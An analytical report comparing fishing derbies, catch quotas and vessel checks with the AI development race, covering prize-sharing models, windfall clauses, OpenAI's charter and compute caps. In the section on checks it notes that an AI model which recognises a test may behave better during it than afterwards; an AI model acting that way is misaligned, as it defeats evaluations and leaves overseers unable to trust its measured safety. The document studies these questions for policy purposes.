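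The captain had a quota, but he was still in a hurry. The processing plant at St. Paul was due to close between 20 and 25 February, and he had 191,000 pounds of crab to catch and deliver by then. He had never missed a delivery date in 23 years. He discussed exchanging part of his catch with another boat in his cooperative the evening before the sinking. The owner called such exchanges routine, but the captain didn't arrange one. Witnesses said afterwards that the plant would have stayed open until the last boat had unloaded.

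He was late partly because he had spent 27 days fishing for cod, 17 more than the year before. The cod fishery had no individual quotas, and former crew members speculated that he also wanted a larger catch history in case the authorities later introduced them. If the crew members were right, the haste came from a race in a neighbouring fishery and the prospect of quotas based on past catches.

Other captains did use the freedom to wait. The Silver Spray anchored at St. Paul because of the forecast, and the Polar Sea stopped four times, for about five hours each, so that the crew could break off ice. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Destination's sinking was the captain's decision to carry on in heavy freezing spray without enough margin of stability and without doing enough about the ice.

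A safety check protects a crew less if the limit it enforces is wrong. Another crab boat, the Scandies Rose, sank in 2019, and the NTSB blamed inaccurate stability instructions and heavy ice on one side of the boat. Lincoln and Woodley had already warned that 69% of the boats examined over three years had stability letters more than five years old, although naval architects recommended reviewing them every five years.

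### Two findings about halibut

No dockside programme of this kind complicates the record for halibut and sablefish, and the case for quotas there looks strong at first. Lincoln and Lucas report that the death rate in the halibut fishery fell by 81% after quotas arrived in 1995, and the rate of search and rescue missions fell by 47%. The underlying study compared 1991–94 with the next six years.

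Case, Lucas and Syron of NIOSH later extended the series to 2015 for the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's twenty-year review, and counted 32 deaths over the 25 years. Nobody died in the first three years under quotas, but the death rate then rose sharply several times, in some years above its pre-quota level. In 2005 and 2006, four vessel disasters killed seven people. Over the whole period, they found no significant trend (rate ratio 0.971, p = 0.689).

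A ratio of 0.971 means that the estimated death rate fell by about 3% a year, assuming the model measures change per year, as such models usually do. That would halve the rate over 24 years. The p-value means that if there had been no trend, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 69% of the time. It also implies that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 16% a year to a rise of about 12%. The longer study is therefore too imprecise to show whether quotas saved lives.

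It also tests for a steady trend, which is a poor way to detect the effect of a single change in 1995. If quotas had cut the death rate at once and it had then stayed level, there would be no trend in 21 of the 25 years. The authors acknowledge that they had only four years of data from before quotas and none from the 1980s, when the rate may have been higher. They estimated crew sizes from what the industry told them and reused the 2012 working-time figures for the last three years.

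The earlier finding has different weaknesses. Only 17 people died from 1991 to 2000, so one bad sinking can change the rate for a year. Fishermen at a workshop for the Council's review also pointed out that new Coast Guard safety rules were taking effect at about the same time, and the early study had no comparison fleet to separate the effect of those rules from that of quotas. Rescue figures depend less on a handful of accidents, but the Coast Guard doesn't record what a boat was fishing for when it called for help. The Council built its own rescue series, which declines slightly, by matching the names of rescued boats to a list of halibut and sablefish boats, so the series could include a boat that got into trouble while fishing for salmon.

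Fishing was still dangerous once crews could take their time. Severe weather contributed to all four fatal vessel disasters from 2001 to 2015. Four other people drowned after falling overboard, none of them wearing a flotation device, and one died of a drug overdose. The NIOSH study concludes that quotas have probably reduced the hazards somewhat. This seems right, but 81% is too precise and too optimistic as an estimate of the lasting effect.

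### Fishing in high winds

Deaths are too rare to reveal much about a single fishery, but skippers decide every day whether to go out. In *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016) therefore studied how often boats set out in bad weather. They looked at the sablefish fishery off the US West Coast, where the main season had lasted five to ten days before full quotas began in 2001. After the change, the rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79%. The rate of safety incidents that the Coast Guard reported fell by 87%, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016).

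In *A Safer Catch?* (2022), Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan extended the work to eight American fisheries. They matched each boat's trips with the average wind at its port of departure that day, and counted the wind as high if it exceeded a threshold suited to the region. Where they could, they compared each fishery with a similar one that had kept its old rules. For sablefish this gave a fall of about 40%, roughly half the original estimate, so it is more certain that there was a fall than how large it was.

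The sablefish fishery also provided an unusual test, because the same boats worked under both systems in the same year. In the last few years before full quotas, they raced in a short main season and then returned for a "mop-up" season, in which each boat had its own small catch limit. The rate of high-wind trips in the mop-up seasons was about 70% lower than expected from the comparison.

The researchers also estimated how much extra revenue would persuade a boat to go out in high wind. Their model predicts the odds of a trip from expected revenue and an indicator for high wind. If γ is the effect of $1,000 of expected revenue and δ is the effect of high wind, which is negative, then:

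extra revenue needed, in thousands of dollars = −δ/γ

For small scallop boats in the Atlantic, the figures before quotas were −1.642 and 0.727, so about $2,260 of extra revenue would have made up for the wind. Under quotas it took about $6,030. For Pacific whiting, the amount rose from about $3,900 to $14,300. Crews lost less by staying in port under quotas, so they wanted more money to go out in a storm, even if they were no more afraid of storms than before.

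Not every fleet changed its behaviour, as Pfeiffer and colleagues' results show:

| Fishery | Season before quotas (days) | Change in the rate of high-wind trips |
|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 | Down about 40% |
| Bering Sea snow and tanner crab | 16 | Down by roughly half |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper, grouper and tilefish | 99 for snapper, all year for the others | Down about a third |
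| Atlantic scallops, small boats | All year | Down 24% |
| Bristol Bay red king crab | 4.5 | No significant change |
| Pacific whiting | 161 | No significant change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | All year | Up more than 50% |

(Two of the eight fisheries share the Gulf of Mexico row. For snow and tanner crab the paper's text has 44%, while its coefficient works out at 55%.)

The king crab fishery showed no such fall, so it is a poor example to cite as proof that ending a derby makes crews cautious. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that the crews still had to finish in time for the snow crab season. Many whiting boats also had a deadline, because they had to leave for the pollock season in Alaska. Neither crab fishery had a suitable control, which weakens the evidence for both the fall in the snow crab fishery and the lack of one in the king crab fishery.

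The groundfish trawlers had never raced. Before quotas, two-monthly catch limits had spread their fishing over the year. When quotas replaced those limits, the boats packed their fishing into fewer days, probably to save money and leave time for Dungeness crab, shrimp and salmon, to which they had no secure rights. The size of the increase is uncertain because the trawlers and the comparison boats were already on different trends, but the increase appeared with every comparison group tested. It suggests that owners use the flexibility a quota gives them for whatever pays best, which is only sometimes safer fishing.

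The number of high-wind trips also reflects only part of the danger. Severe weather contributed to 61% of fatal vessel disasters in American fishing between 2000 and 2009, according to Lincoln and Lucas. But falls overboard accounted for nearly a third of all deaths, and none of the 155 people who died that way was wearing a flotation device. A quota gives crews time to put on flotation devices but doesn't require them to wear one.

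### Checks and slower competition in AI

None of these studies mentions AI, so any lesson for its developers is an inference. The most encouraging one is that a check can work while a race continues. The Coast Guard didn't have to end the crab derby before it could hold back an overloaded boat. Similarly, a government could require tests for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, and stop a developer from releasing a model that failed until the developer had fixed the fault. The developer would still be racing, but could not gain by skipping the test. (Who should carry out such tests, and with what access to the developers, is a question about monitoring.)

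The crab checks had advantages that an AI check would lack. Investigators knew how the boats were sinking, a naval architect had already set a limit for each boat, and an officer could count the pots in 15 minutes. No one has an equally well-founded limit for an AI model, and a test designed for last year's models may be as misleading as the Destination's old booklet. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than afterwards, whereas a crab pot's weight does not change during an inspection.

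Slower competition would help here, because a developer in a close race has strong reasons to resist a long test or press for a weaker one. A delay would set it back less if its rivals were also waiting. Even during the derby, Alaska's 48-hour postponements held back every boat at once, so no captain lost his place by staying in port.

But reducing what developers lose by being cautious might change their behaviour less than it changed fishing crews', because the people who died in derbies were mainly the ones racing. About 40% of those who died in American fishing between 2000 and 2009 were captains. A captain who waits out a storm protects his own life, and usually the lives of people he knows. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model may mostly harm people with no connection to the company, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

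A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let H be the expected harm that a delay would prevent, a the fraction of that harm that would fall on whoever decides, and D the cost of the delay to them. If they consider only their own interests, they wait when:

a·H > D

Suppose that a delay prevents $2 million of expected harm, and costs $3 million in a race but $1 million without one. A captain who would bear all of the harm sails during the race but waits once it is over. A developer that would bear a tenth of the harm counts only $200,000 of it, so it goes ahead in both cases, even though ending the race cuts the cost of delay by two-thirds.

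The numbers are invented, and real developers have other reasons for care. A serious accident could cost them customers and bring lawsuits or strict regulation, and many of their employees would not want to hurt anyone. A large enough catastrophe would also harm them along with everyone else. Still, a developer with a few extra months could easily spend them making its model more capable instead of safer, much as the trawler owners used their new freedom to fish more efficiently. Making developers legally liable for harm to outsiders would raise a. A compulsory check would not depend on a, provided it tested for the right danger and somebody had the power to stop the release.

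## What AI developers race for, and whether it can be shared

Halibut quotas slowed crews down because they gave each crew a fixed share of the catch they had been racing for. To slow AI developers the same way, an authority would have to work out what they are racing for and promise each of them a share of it before anyone won.

### What is in the prize

The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might gain new markets, influence over technical standards, diplomatic leverage and a military advantage, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND. The study defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. It cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Companies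 also compete for researchers and investors.

Money is the easiest part to divide. A company can promise others a percentage of its future profits without knowing how large they will be, much as a quota holder owns a percentage of a catch limit that changes every year. Nobody can allocate researchers this way, since they choose where to work. But they probably follow pay, compute and the best models, so a scheme that shared those would spread researchers too.

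No agreement can divide a military lead, because two countries can't both be ahead of each other. It can at most ensure that neither falls behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. A share of someone else's profits would not persuade such officials to slow down. This concern isn't limited to governments. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), company co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

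The lead itself may be the hardest part of the prize to share. If the best model speeds up work on the next one, being ahead today helps a developer win later prizes, and the developer may value that far more than this year's profits. A sharing scheme among companies could therefore probably cover little more than the commercial part of the prize. Whether that would slow the race enough depends on how strongly developers respond when the winner can take only part of the prize.

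### Racing for half a prize

The contest among fishing boats needs only one change to answer this. Suppose that n developers compete for a prize worth V. Developer i puts in racing effort e_i, and each unit of effort costs c. The rules divide a fraction s of the prize equally, whatever the order of finish, and the developers compete for the rest in proportion to their effort:

payoff of developer i = sV/n + (1 − s)V·e_i/Σe − c·e_i

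The first term is the same however hard the developer works, so it has no influence on the decision. What remains is the fishing contest with a smaller prize, and each developer's effort comes to:

e = (1 − s)V(n − 1)/(n²c)

Suppose four developers compete for a prize of 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. If they share nothing, each puts in 18.75 units, for a total of 75. Each expects 25, a quarter of the prize, and keeps 6.25 after subtracting the cost of its effort. If the rules divide half the prize equally (s = 0.5), each puts in 9.375 units and the total falls to 37.5. Each still expects 25, but now keeps about 15.6.

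This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the developers are equally capable, that the prize is the same size however fast they go, that each extra unit of effort costs the same, and that all of them trust the promise to share. A developer that expected to win easily would be worse off with equal shares, but the shares do not have to be equal. A fixed amount, whatever its size, does not affect how much effort a developer chooses to make, so the strongest developer could receive more.

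If the rules divided all the profit among developers in advance, nobody would build anything. Fishing quotas avoid this problem because a quota is a right to catch fish, and a crew that stays at home earns nothing. The nearest equivalent for AI would guarantee each developer a share of the market that it still had to serve, such as a fixed share of government contracts, provided its models met a standard. Extending that to ordinary customers would take away their choice of supplier, and with it much of the pressure on developers to offer good products at low prices.

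The simple contest also leaves out the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers it with a model of three laboratories, or labs, that develop AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which usually lowers the total risk of a catastrophe. A lab slows down until one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by less than a certain hurdle:

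hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future. The sensitivity κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the part of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a single rule set the pace for all three labs, the hurdle would be 0.25%, since nobody could win the prize by moving faster. The results for different values of π are as follows:

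| Part of the final value that only the winner gets | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 25% | 8.4% | 29 | 49% |
| None | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| None, and one rule sets the pace for all | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Like setting s = 0.5 in the simpler contest, going from 50% to 25% turns half of what the labs were competing for into a guaranteed share. Capability research falls by more than four-fifths, but the risk falls only from 75% to 49%. Most of the remaining reduction in risk comes from sharing the other half.

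The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Li Gan, the economist who built the model, took the 75% risk from a published scenario, assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and chose κ to produce that behaviour. Income during the race also has no effect on the labs' choices in the model, whereas real developers need revenue every month. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, ending the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common pace, instead of 91%.

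How much each remedy helps also depends on which comes first. If each lab first had to fully count the hazard its own research adds, the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard has, in effect, three times as much reason to hurry for any given prize. Sharing the prize and making developers answer for harm to others are therefore partly substitutes, so a government that achieved one would gain less from adding the other.

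### How many racers, and how much compute

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that when more firms compete, they shift from safety to speed, which raises the risk of "doom" once AGI arrives, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. In their model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms go on racing. In an account by the university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different route and calls these conditions the "suicide region". They arise where the winner takes a large prize and later arrivals get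 little, which sharing the prize would change.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom if there are few firms, because they can then do more safety work alongside their capability work, but it raises the risk if there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

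This result complicates the case for slowing AI by restricting compute, because the same restriction could reduce the danger in an industry with many competitors and increase it in one with few. The AI industry, with four or five leading American companies and several Chinese ones behind them, could count as either. Which one it is depends on how much the firms value winning and how well safety spending works, and nobody has measured either.

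Polborn (2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but the loosest restrictions any developer chooses set the risk for everybody. A single developer is the safest case, and two rivals are usually the worst. Adding more developers beyond two reduces the recklessness, at least where the developers value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe.

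The four-developer contest helps to explain the disagreement. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, two developers put in 25 units each, for a total of 50, while four put in 18.75 each, for a total of 75. Each developer's effort is proportional to (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of developers, and the same factor appears in Polborn's condition for how reckless developers become. Extra rivals can help if the danger comes from the most reckless developer, since each has less chance of winning and so less to gain by cutting corners, but they make things worse if the danger grows with the number of hurried projects. Both seem plausible for AI, so the models give only weak support for merging companies as a safety measure.

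Polborn finds that if a small technical advantage is decisive enough, every developer drops its restrictions entirely, even when they all care far more about surviving than about winning. The same mathematics applies whether developers compete for the whole prize or for shares of it. A rule that made the shares depend less on who had the slightly stronger model would therefore reduce the recklessness, without having to persuade anyone to care more about safety.

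### Whether racing serves the racer

Abraham and colleagues reduce the choice to two countries, each of which can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to finish receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of a catastrophe. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if:

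(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 8. The left-hand side is 12, so both countries accelerate and expect 62 each, although they would have expected 70 each if both had kept to the normal pace. Neither can reach 70 by slowing down alone, because a country that kept to the normal pace while its rival accelerated would expect 50, and the rival would expect 74. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

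Now suppose the winner has to give the loser 15, so that A is 85 and B is 55. (The transfer is this report's addition to the RAND model.) The left-hand side falls to 6, which is less than the cost. A country that accelerates alone now expects 68, less than the 70 it would get by keeping to the normal pace. The winner still ends up 30 ahead of the loser, so the sharing does not have to be complete.

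Restraint is still risky, however. A country that believes its rival is accelerating does better by accelerating too, scoring 62 rather than 56. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game and conclude that each country would need a way to verify what the other was doing. They assume that the two countries are alike and agree about the risks, which may not be true of the United States and China. They also note that the scores would change if coming second had advantages, for instance because the follower could learn from the leader's work.

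Some writers doubt that the dilemma exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in the racer's own interest, because the benefits may be smaller than they look and racing makes the other side more likely to race. act65 suggests that a developer benefits from winning only if it can control what it builds, and that hurrying makes control less likely. If the risk of losing control is large enough, the fastest developer's expected payoff is close to the worst available, so it is in that developer's own interest to slow down.

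People use the race between AI developers both to justify taking risks with other people's lives and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments assume that the incentives really reward speed. If developers only believe that they do, better evidence about the risks could be a much easier way to slow them than dividing the prize.

But evidence that the race is a bad bet would not be enough to make one company stop. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, firms already know that AGI has a negative expected value, and they race anyway because they expect the others to. A company would also have to believe that stopping would change what its rivals did, and the models differ on that. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals respond only partly. If one lab cuts its capability research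 almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve.

### Where the comparison with fish breaks

Halibut are already in the sea when the season opens, whereas AI developers create the capability they compete over. Biologists can estimate a safe catch, but nobody can produce a similar figure for how much AI there will be to divide. The best reply to this objection is that a race requires a limited reward, not a limited stock. Customers have limited budgets in any one year, and when one company wins a large contract, the others lose it. That is enough for the contest model to apply, and developers can agree on profit shares without knowing the total. Slowing development can still do harm that slowing fishing doesn't. Halibut left in the water in March are still there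 in June, but when a medicine is delayed, patients may die before it arrives.

A second difference is that many developers can use the same discovery at once, whereas a fish that one boat lands is gone for all the others. This can help slow the race, because a lead is less worth racing for if rivals quickly copy it. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and any hazard its research adds applies to the frontier they all share. The labs slow to the same pace that a common rule would set.

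In practice, copying would have a much weaker effect. Even a short delay before publication restores some of the lead, and any research that a lab keeps private restores more. Published findings would also reach people who want to misuse them and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A developer that has spent billions on research has reason to guard it more closely as copying gets easier. Copying already shares part of the prize without anyone's agreement, but relying on it as policy would be risky.

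According to act65, overfishing eventually leaves nothing for anyone to catch, which gives fishing nations a reason to cooperate that AI developers lack. AI capability does not run out with use, and the leader may gain more by continuing. This is a good objection to comparing AI development with overfishing, but a much weaker one to comparing it with the derby. In the derby, the catch limit protected the fish and the crews never found it in their interest to slow down, so in this respect AI development is more like the derby.

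Another part of act65's argument applies to the derby as well. Halibut crews met again every year, so a crew that did badly could make up for it later, and regulators could see what had gone wrong and try something else. The most pessimistic accounts of AI have only one round, in which the winner secures its position for good. Abraham and colleagues examine something in between, where countries earn a return in every round until AGI arrives. If p is the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, two countries can sustain the normal pace when:

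((1 − p)/p)·((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

C is what a country earns per round while both keep to the normal pace, and F is what it earns if it accelerates alone. With the earlier figures (A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3, c = 8), the second bracket is 4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country has to earn only about 0.44 more per round at the normal pace than it would by accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 4 more. Income from today's products can therefore hold back a race while AGI seems distant, but becomes less able to as AGI gets closer, so an agreement to share would be easier to reach early.

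The compounding lead is the most serious break in the analogy with fishing, and if Amodei is right that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, the compounding has already begun. In Gan's model it would mean a larger κ, because a month's head start would have more effect on who won. Doubling κ in the model leads the labs to put 95% of their compute into capability research, the most it allows, and raises the risk of catastrophe to 81%.

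The best reply is that the hurdle in the same formula depends on κ multiplied by π, so if faster research doubled the importance of a head start, halving the part of the prize reserved for the winner would cancel it out. A compounding lead therefore requires more sharing but doesn't rule it out in principle. In practice, though, it might be impossible to hold a developer that is far enough ahead to its promise to share, whereas a skipper who has a good season is still subject to the Coast Guard and the courts.

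### Promising the profits

The best-known scheme for sharing the prize is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under it, a developer commits in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Its original purpose was fairness. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether it would also make the race safer.

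They began with a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each firm has a certain capability and can give up some of its speed for safety. The fastest firm wins, and its level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how bad a rival's victory seems to a firm compared with a disaster. If the leading firm's capability exceeds the next firm's by Δ, and everyone knows it, then:

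winner's safety = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

The leader uses its advantage to buy safety, but only as much as it can afford without being overtaken. The clause makes defeat less painful, because the losers care to some degree about the causes that receive the money. If the winner gives away a fraction τ of the profits, the enmity shrinks by a factor of:

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

Here w measures how little the firms value the donations, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Suppose Δ is 0.2, e is 0.8 and w is 0.2. Without a clause the winner's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. A pledge of half the profits raises it to 0.45, and a pledge of about 79% raises it to 1. With the larger pledge the winner keeps only about a fifth of the money but is much better off than without a clause, because it no longer risks losing all of it in a disaster. Bova and colleagues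 find more generally that firms have most to gain from joining when the competition is most dangerous.

If the firms place no value on the donations (w = 1), the factor in the formula is 1 and the clause has no effect, however large it is. In this model a disaster wipes out the prize, so giving the prize away reduces what a firm stands to lose from a disaster as much as what it stands to win. In the simpler contest, where firms spend money on their effort, they would slow down even if the shared half of the prize vanished. Real developers both spend money and risk disaster. It would therefore be safer to pay some of the prize to the losing developers, who certainly value it, than to rely on them valuing the winner's donations.

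Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so a firm that joins is never bound alone. They are less convincing about enforcement than about joining. They show that firms would seldom want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but acknowledge that a firm that had already won might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

OpenAI has already promised part of its gains to the public. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns a stake in OpenAI's business and has begun with a commitment of $25 billion, part of it for curing diseases, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. This may do a great deal of good, but it doesn't share the prize among competing developers. Google and Anthropic receive nothing from it if OpenAI wins, and the Foundation's stake is worth more the better OpenAI does.

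If developers owned parts of one another, each would lose less when a rival won. In the four-developer contest, if each company's owners held 10% of each of the three rivals and 70% of their own company, total racing effort would fall from 75 to about 64. If they held 20% of each rival and 40% of their own company, it would fall to 37.5, the same as sharing half the prize. Small holdings would therefore reduce racing only a little, and holdings large enough to halve it would come close to a merger. The calculation also assumes that managers act in the interest of all their owners' holdings, which they might not do if their pay is tied to their own company's success. Cross-ownership would also give companies less reason to undercut each other's prices, so competition authorities would probably object.

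### Standing aside or joining forces

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's promise to step aside seems to be formally still in force, but the company gives it much less prominence. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, lists the promise as having survived along with the rest of the charter. Altman's newer statement, *Our principles* (2026), does not repeat it. He expects only that there will be periods when OpenAI has to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious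 safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported this as the end of the promise, which goes further than the documents do.

Even if fully honored, the promise in OpenAI's charter would be a poor substitute for a quota. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to success. The charter also doesn't entitle OpenAI to anything in return for stepping aside, so the company would be giving up its claim to the prize just when the prize seemed nearest. Fishers with quotas don't have to make that sacrifice. To work like a quota, the promise would need to be mutual and to guarantee the developer that stood aside a share of the profits.

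A joint project would go further and replace the competitors with a single organisation. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Altman had described this to his staff as one of three proposals under discussion in the industry. Long Yue's Chinese account of the report, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, adds that the idea goes back to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The project would merge the main AI companies or pool their output in an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would supply new models to the participating countries. Altman preferred an international inspection agency.

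In the contest model, a single developer puts no effort into racing. But if the American companies merged into one developer and the Chinese companies into another, the two would together still spend half the value of the prize on competing for it. Polborn also finds that two is the most dangerous number of competitors. National mergers might therefore end the commercial race but intensify the military one.

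Developers would also need legal permission to share the prize. The leading American companies were already working together on safety by September 2026 (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*), and their worries about antitrust law made many people suspicious of their motives. Gan thinks the law should treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Sharing revenue looks much more like an agreement on prices or output, so it would probably require legislation. The companies show little sign of asking for it. According to Long, Altman told his staff that OpenAI could not currently give way in the competition.

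## Limits on equipment, computing power and time

Sharing a prize requires someone to decide how much each competitor gets. Limits on boats, chips or days avoid that dispute, which is probably why fishery managers tried them first and why most proposals for slowing AI take the same form. But these input controls restrict only the inputs they name, and competitors who still gain by being quick can add more of the others.

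### What a crab licence left free

Licence limits had left the Bering Sea crab fleet with far more catching power than it needed. Licences limit the number of boats, but an owner who holds one can still fit a bigger engine to reach the grounds sooner, hire another deckhand so the crew can work in shifts, or buy better electronics for finding crab. Each purchase pays for itself if it wins enough crab that another boat would have caught. If a rule limited engines, owners would spend the money on faster pot-hauling machinery, and if it limited machinery, they would spend it on something else. Economists call this kind of spending capital stuffing.

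In the formula for the length of a season, a licence limit holds down E, the number of boats, but not q, the fraction of the stock that each boat catches in a day. The crab records offer a rough guide to q, because Lincoln and Woodley list the pots that crews lifted in the last four derbies for red king crab:

| Season | Boats | Pots lifted per boat per day | Pots lifted per day by the whole fleet |
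|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 230 | 92 | 21,100 |
| 2002 | 241 | 95 | 22,800 |
| 2003 | 250 | 103 | 25,700 |
| 2004 | 251 | 121 | 30,300 |

The number of boats grew by 9%, while the number of pots each boat lifted per day grew by 32%. By 2004 the fleet was lifting 44% more pots a day, and the extra boats accounted for only about a quarter of that increase. If each pot had caught as much as before, the fleet would have filled the same catch limit in about 30% less time.

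The figures don't show how the crews did it. Boats of 125 feet or more made up 30% of the fleet in 2001 and 29% in 2004, so bigger boats were not the reason. The boats may have had better gear or larger crews, or the crews may have slept less. Snow crab crews, by contrast, worked at about the same daily pace in 2005 as in 2002. Four seasons in one fishery are weak evidence of how large the effect usually is, but they show how much crews can still raise their daily pace under a licence.

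### What a compute cap would count

A compute cap is an input control, much more like a crab licence than a catch share, because it promises no developer any part of the reward. Larsen and Dean (2026), who work at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, use a similar classification in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They argue that a proposal can slow development only by cutting an input, such as compute or labour, or by adding a safeguard that makes developers use their inputs less efficiently.

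Compute is an attractive input to limit. Developers can't train a model without it, and regulators can estimate it before training and check it afterwards, according to the legal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

There is no agreed standard for which operations to count. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. They leave out trial runs and later training in particular skills. The European Union's AI Act counts all the compute a developer uses to make a model more capable before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. Under the narrower definition, a developer could move work from the final run into uncounted stages, much as a licensed boat owner could buy a bigger engine. Both definitions omit the compute used to run a model after release,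 although models can often give better answers if they reason for longer.

Existing laws set compute thresholds above which developers may have to report to the authorities, test their models for dangerous capabilities or monitor incidents, but they don't limit how much compute developers can use. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations. President Biden set one at 10²⁶ in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold but signed another, SB 53, in 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using thresholds to trigger such duties, not to cap compute, because compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

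A draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require its signatories to ban the development, possession and use of any AI system above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European line. The ban would almost certainly cover the leading models already on sale, so it would do much more than slow their successors. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. The countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit, and an international agency could lift it given compelling evidence that human-level AI was safe to build.

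The treaty's ceiling applies to each system, not to the total compute used across all systems. Any number of developers could train any number of models just below the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Whoever got the most out of those operations would have the best model, so developers would still race, but to use compute more efficiently.

### How better methods wear a cap away

Suppose that a law fixes the cap at C operations, and that better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year. After t years, a developer working at the cap can build a model that would originally have taken:

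C·gᵗ operations

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, which makes g about 2.5. After two years, a developer at the cap could build what once took 6.3 times as much compute, and after three years, 16 times as much. Under the draft treaty, developers could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what had previously required 10²⁵ after only about two and a half years.

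The nine-month figure comes from before AI systems did much of the research, so it probably understates how fast methods improve now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If better methods also arrived twice as fast, they would have the same effect as doubling compute every four and a half months, and g would be about 6.3. After two years, a developer at the cap could then build what once took 40 times as much compute. This is only an illustration, because METR measured how fast the models improved, which depends on more than algorithms.

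To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 1.6 × 10²³ after two years at the slower rate, or to 2.5 × 10²² at the faster one. Halibut managers were in much the same position when they kept shortening the season, but they could see from the landings how quickly the fleet was catching fish, whereas an AI developer that finds a more efficient method has good reason to keep it private. As the cap falls, more organisations can afford to exceed it, so the regulator has more of them to watch.

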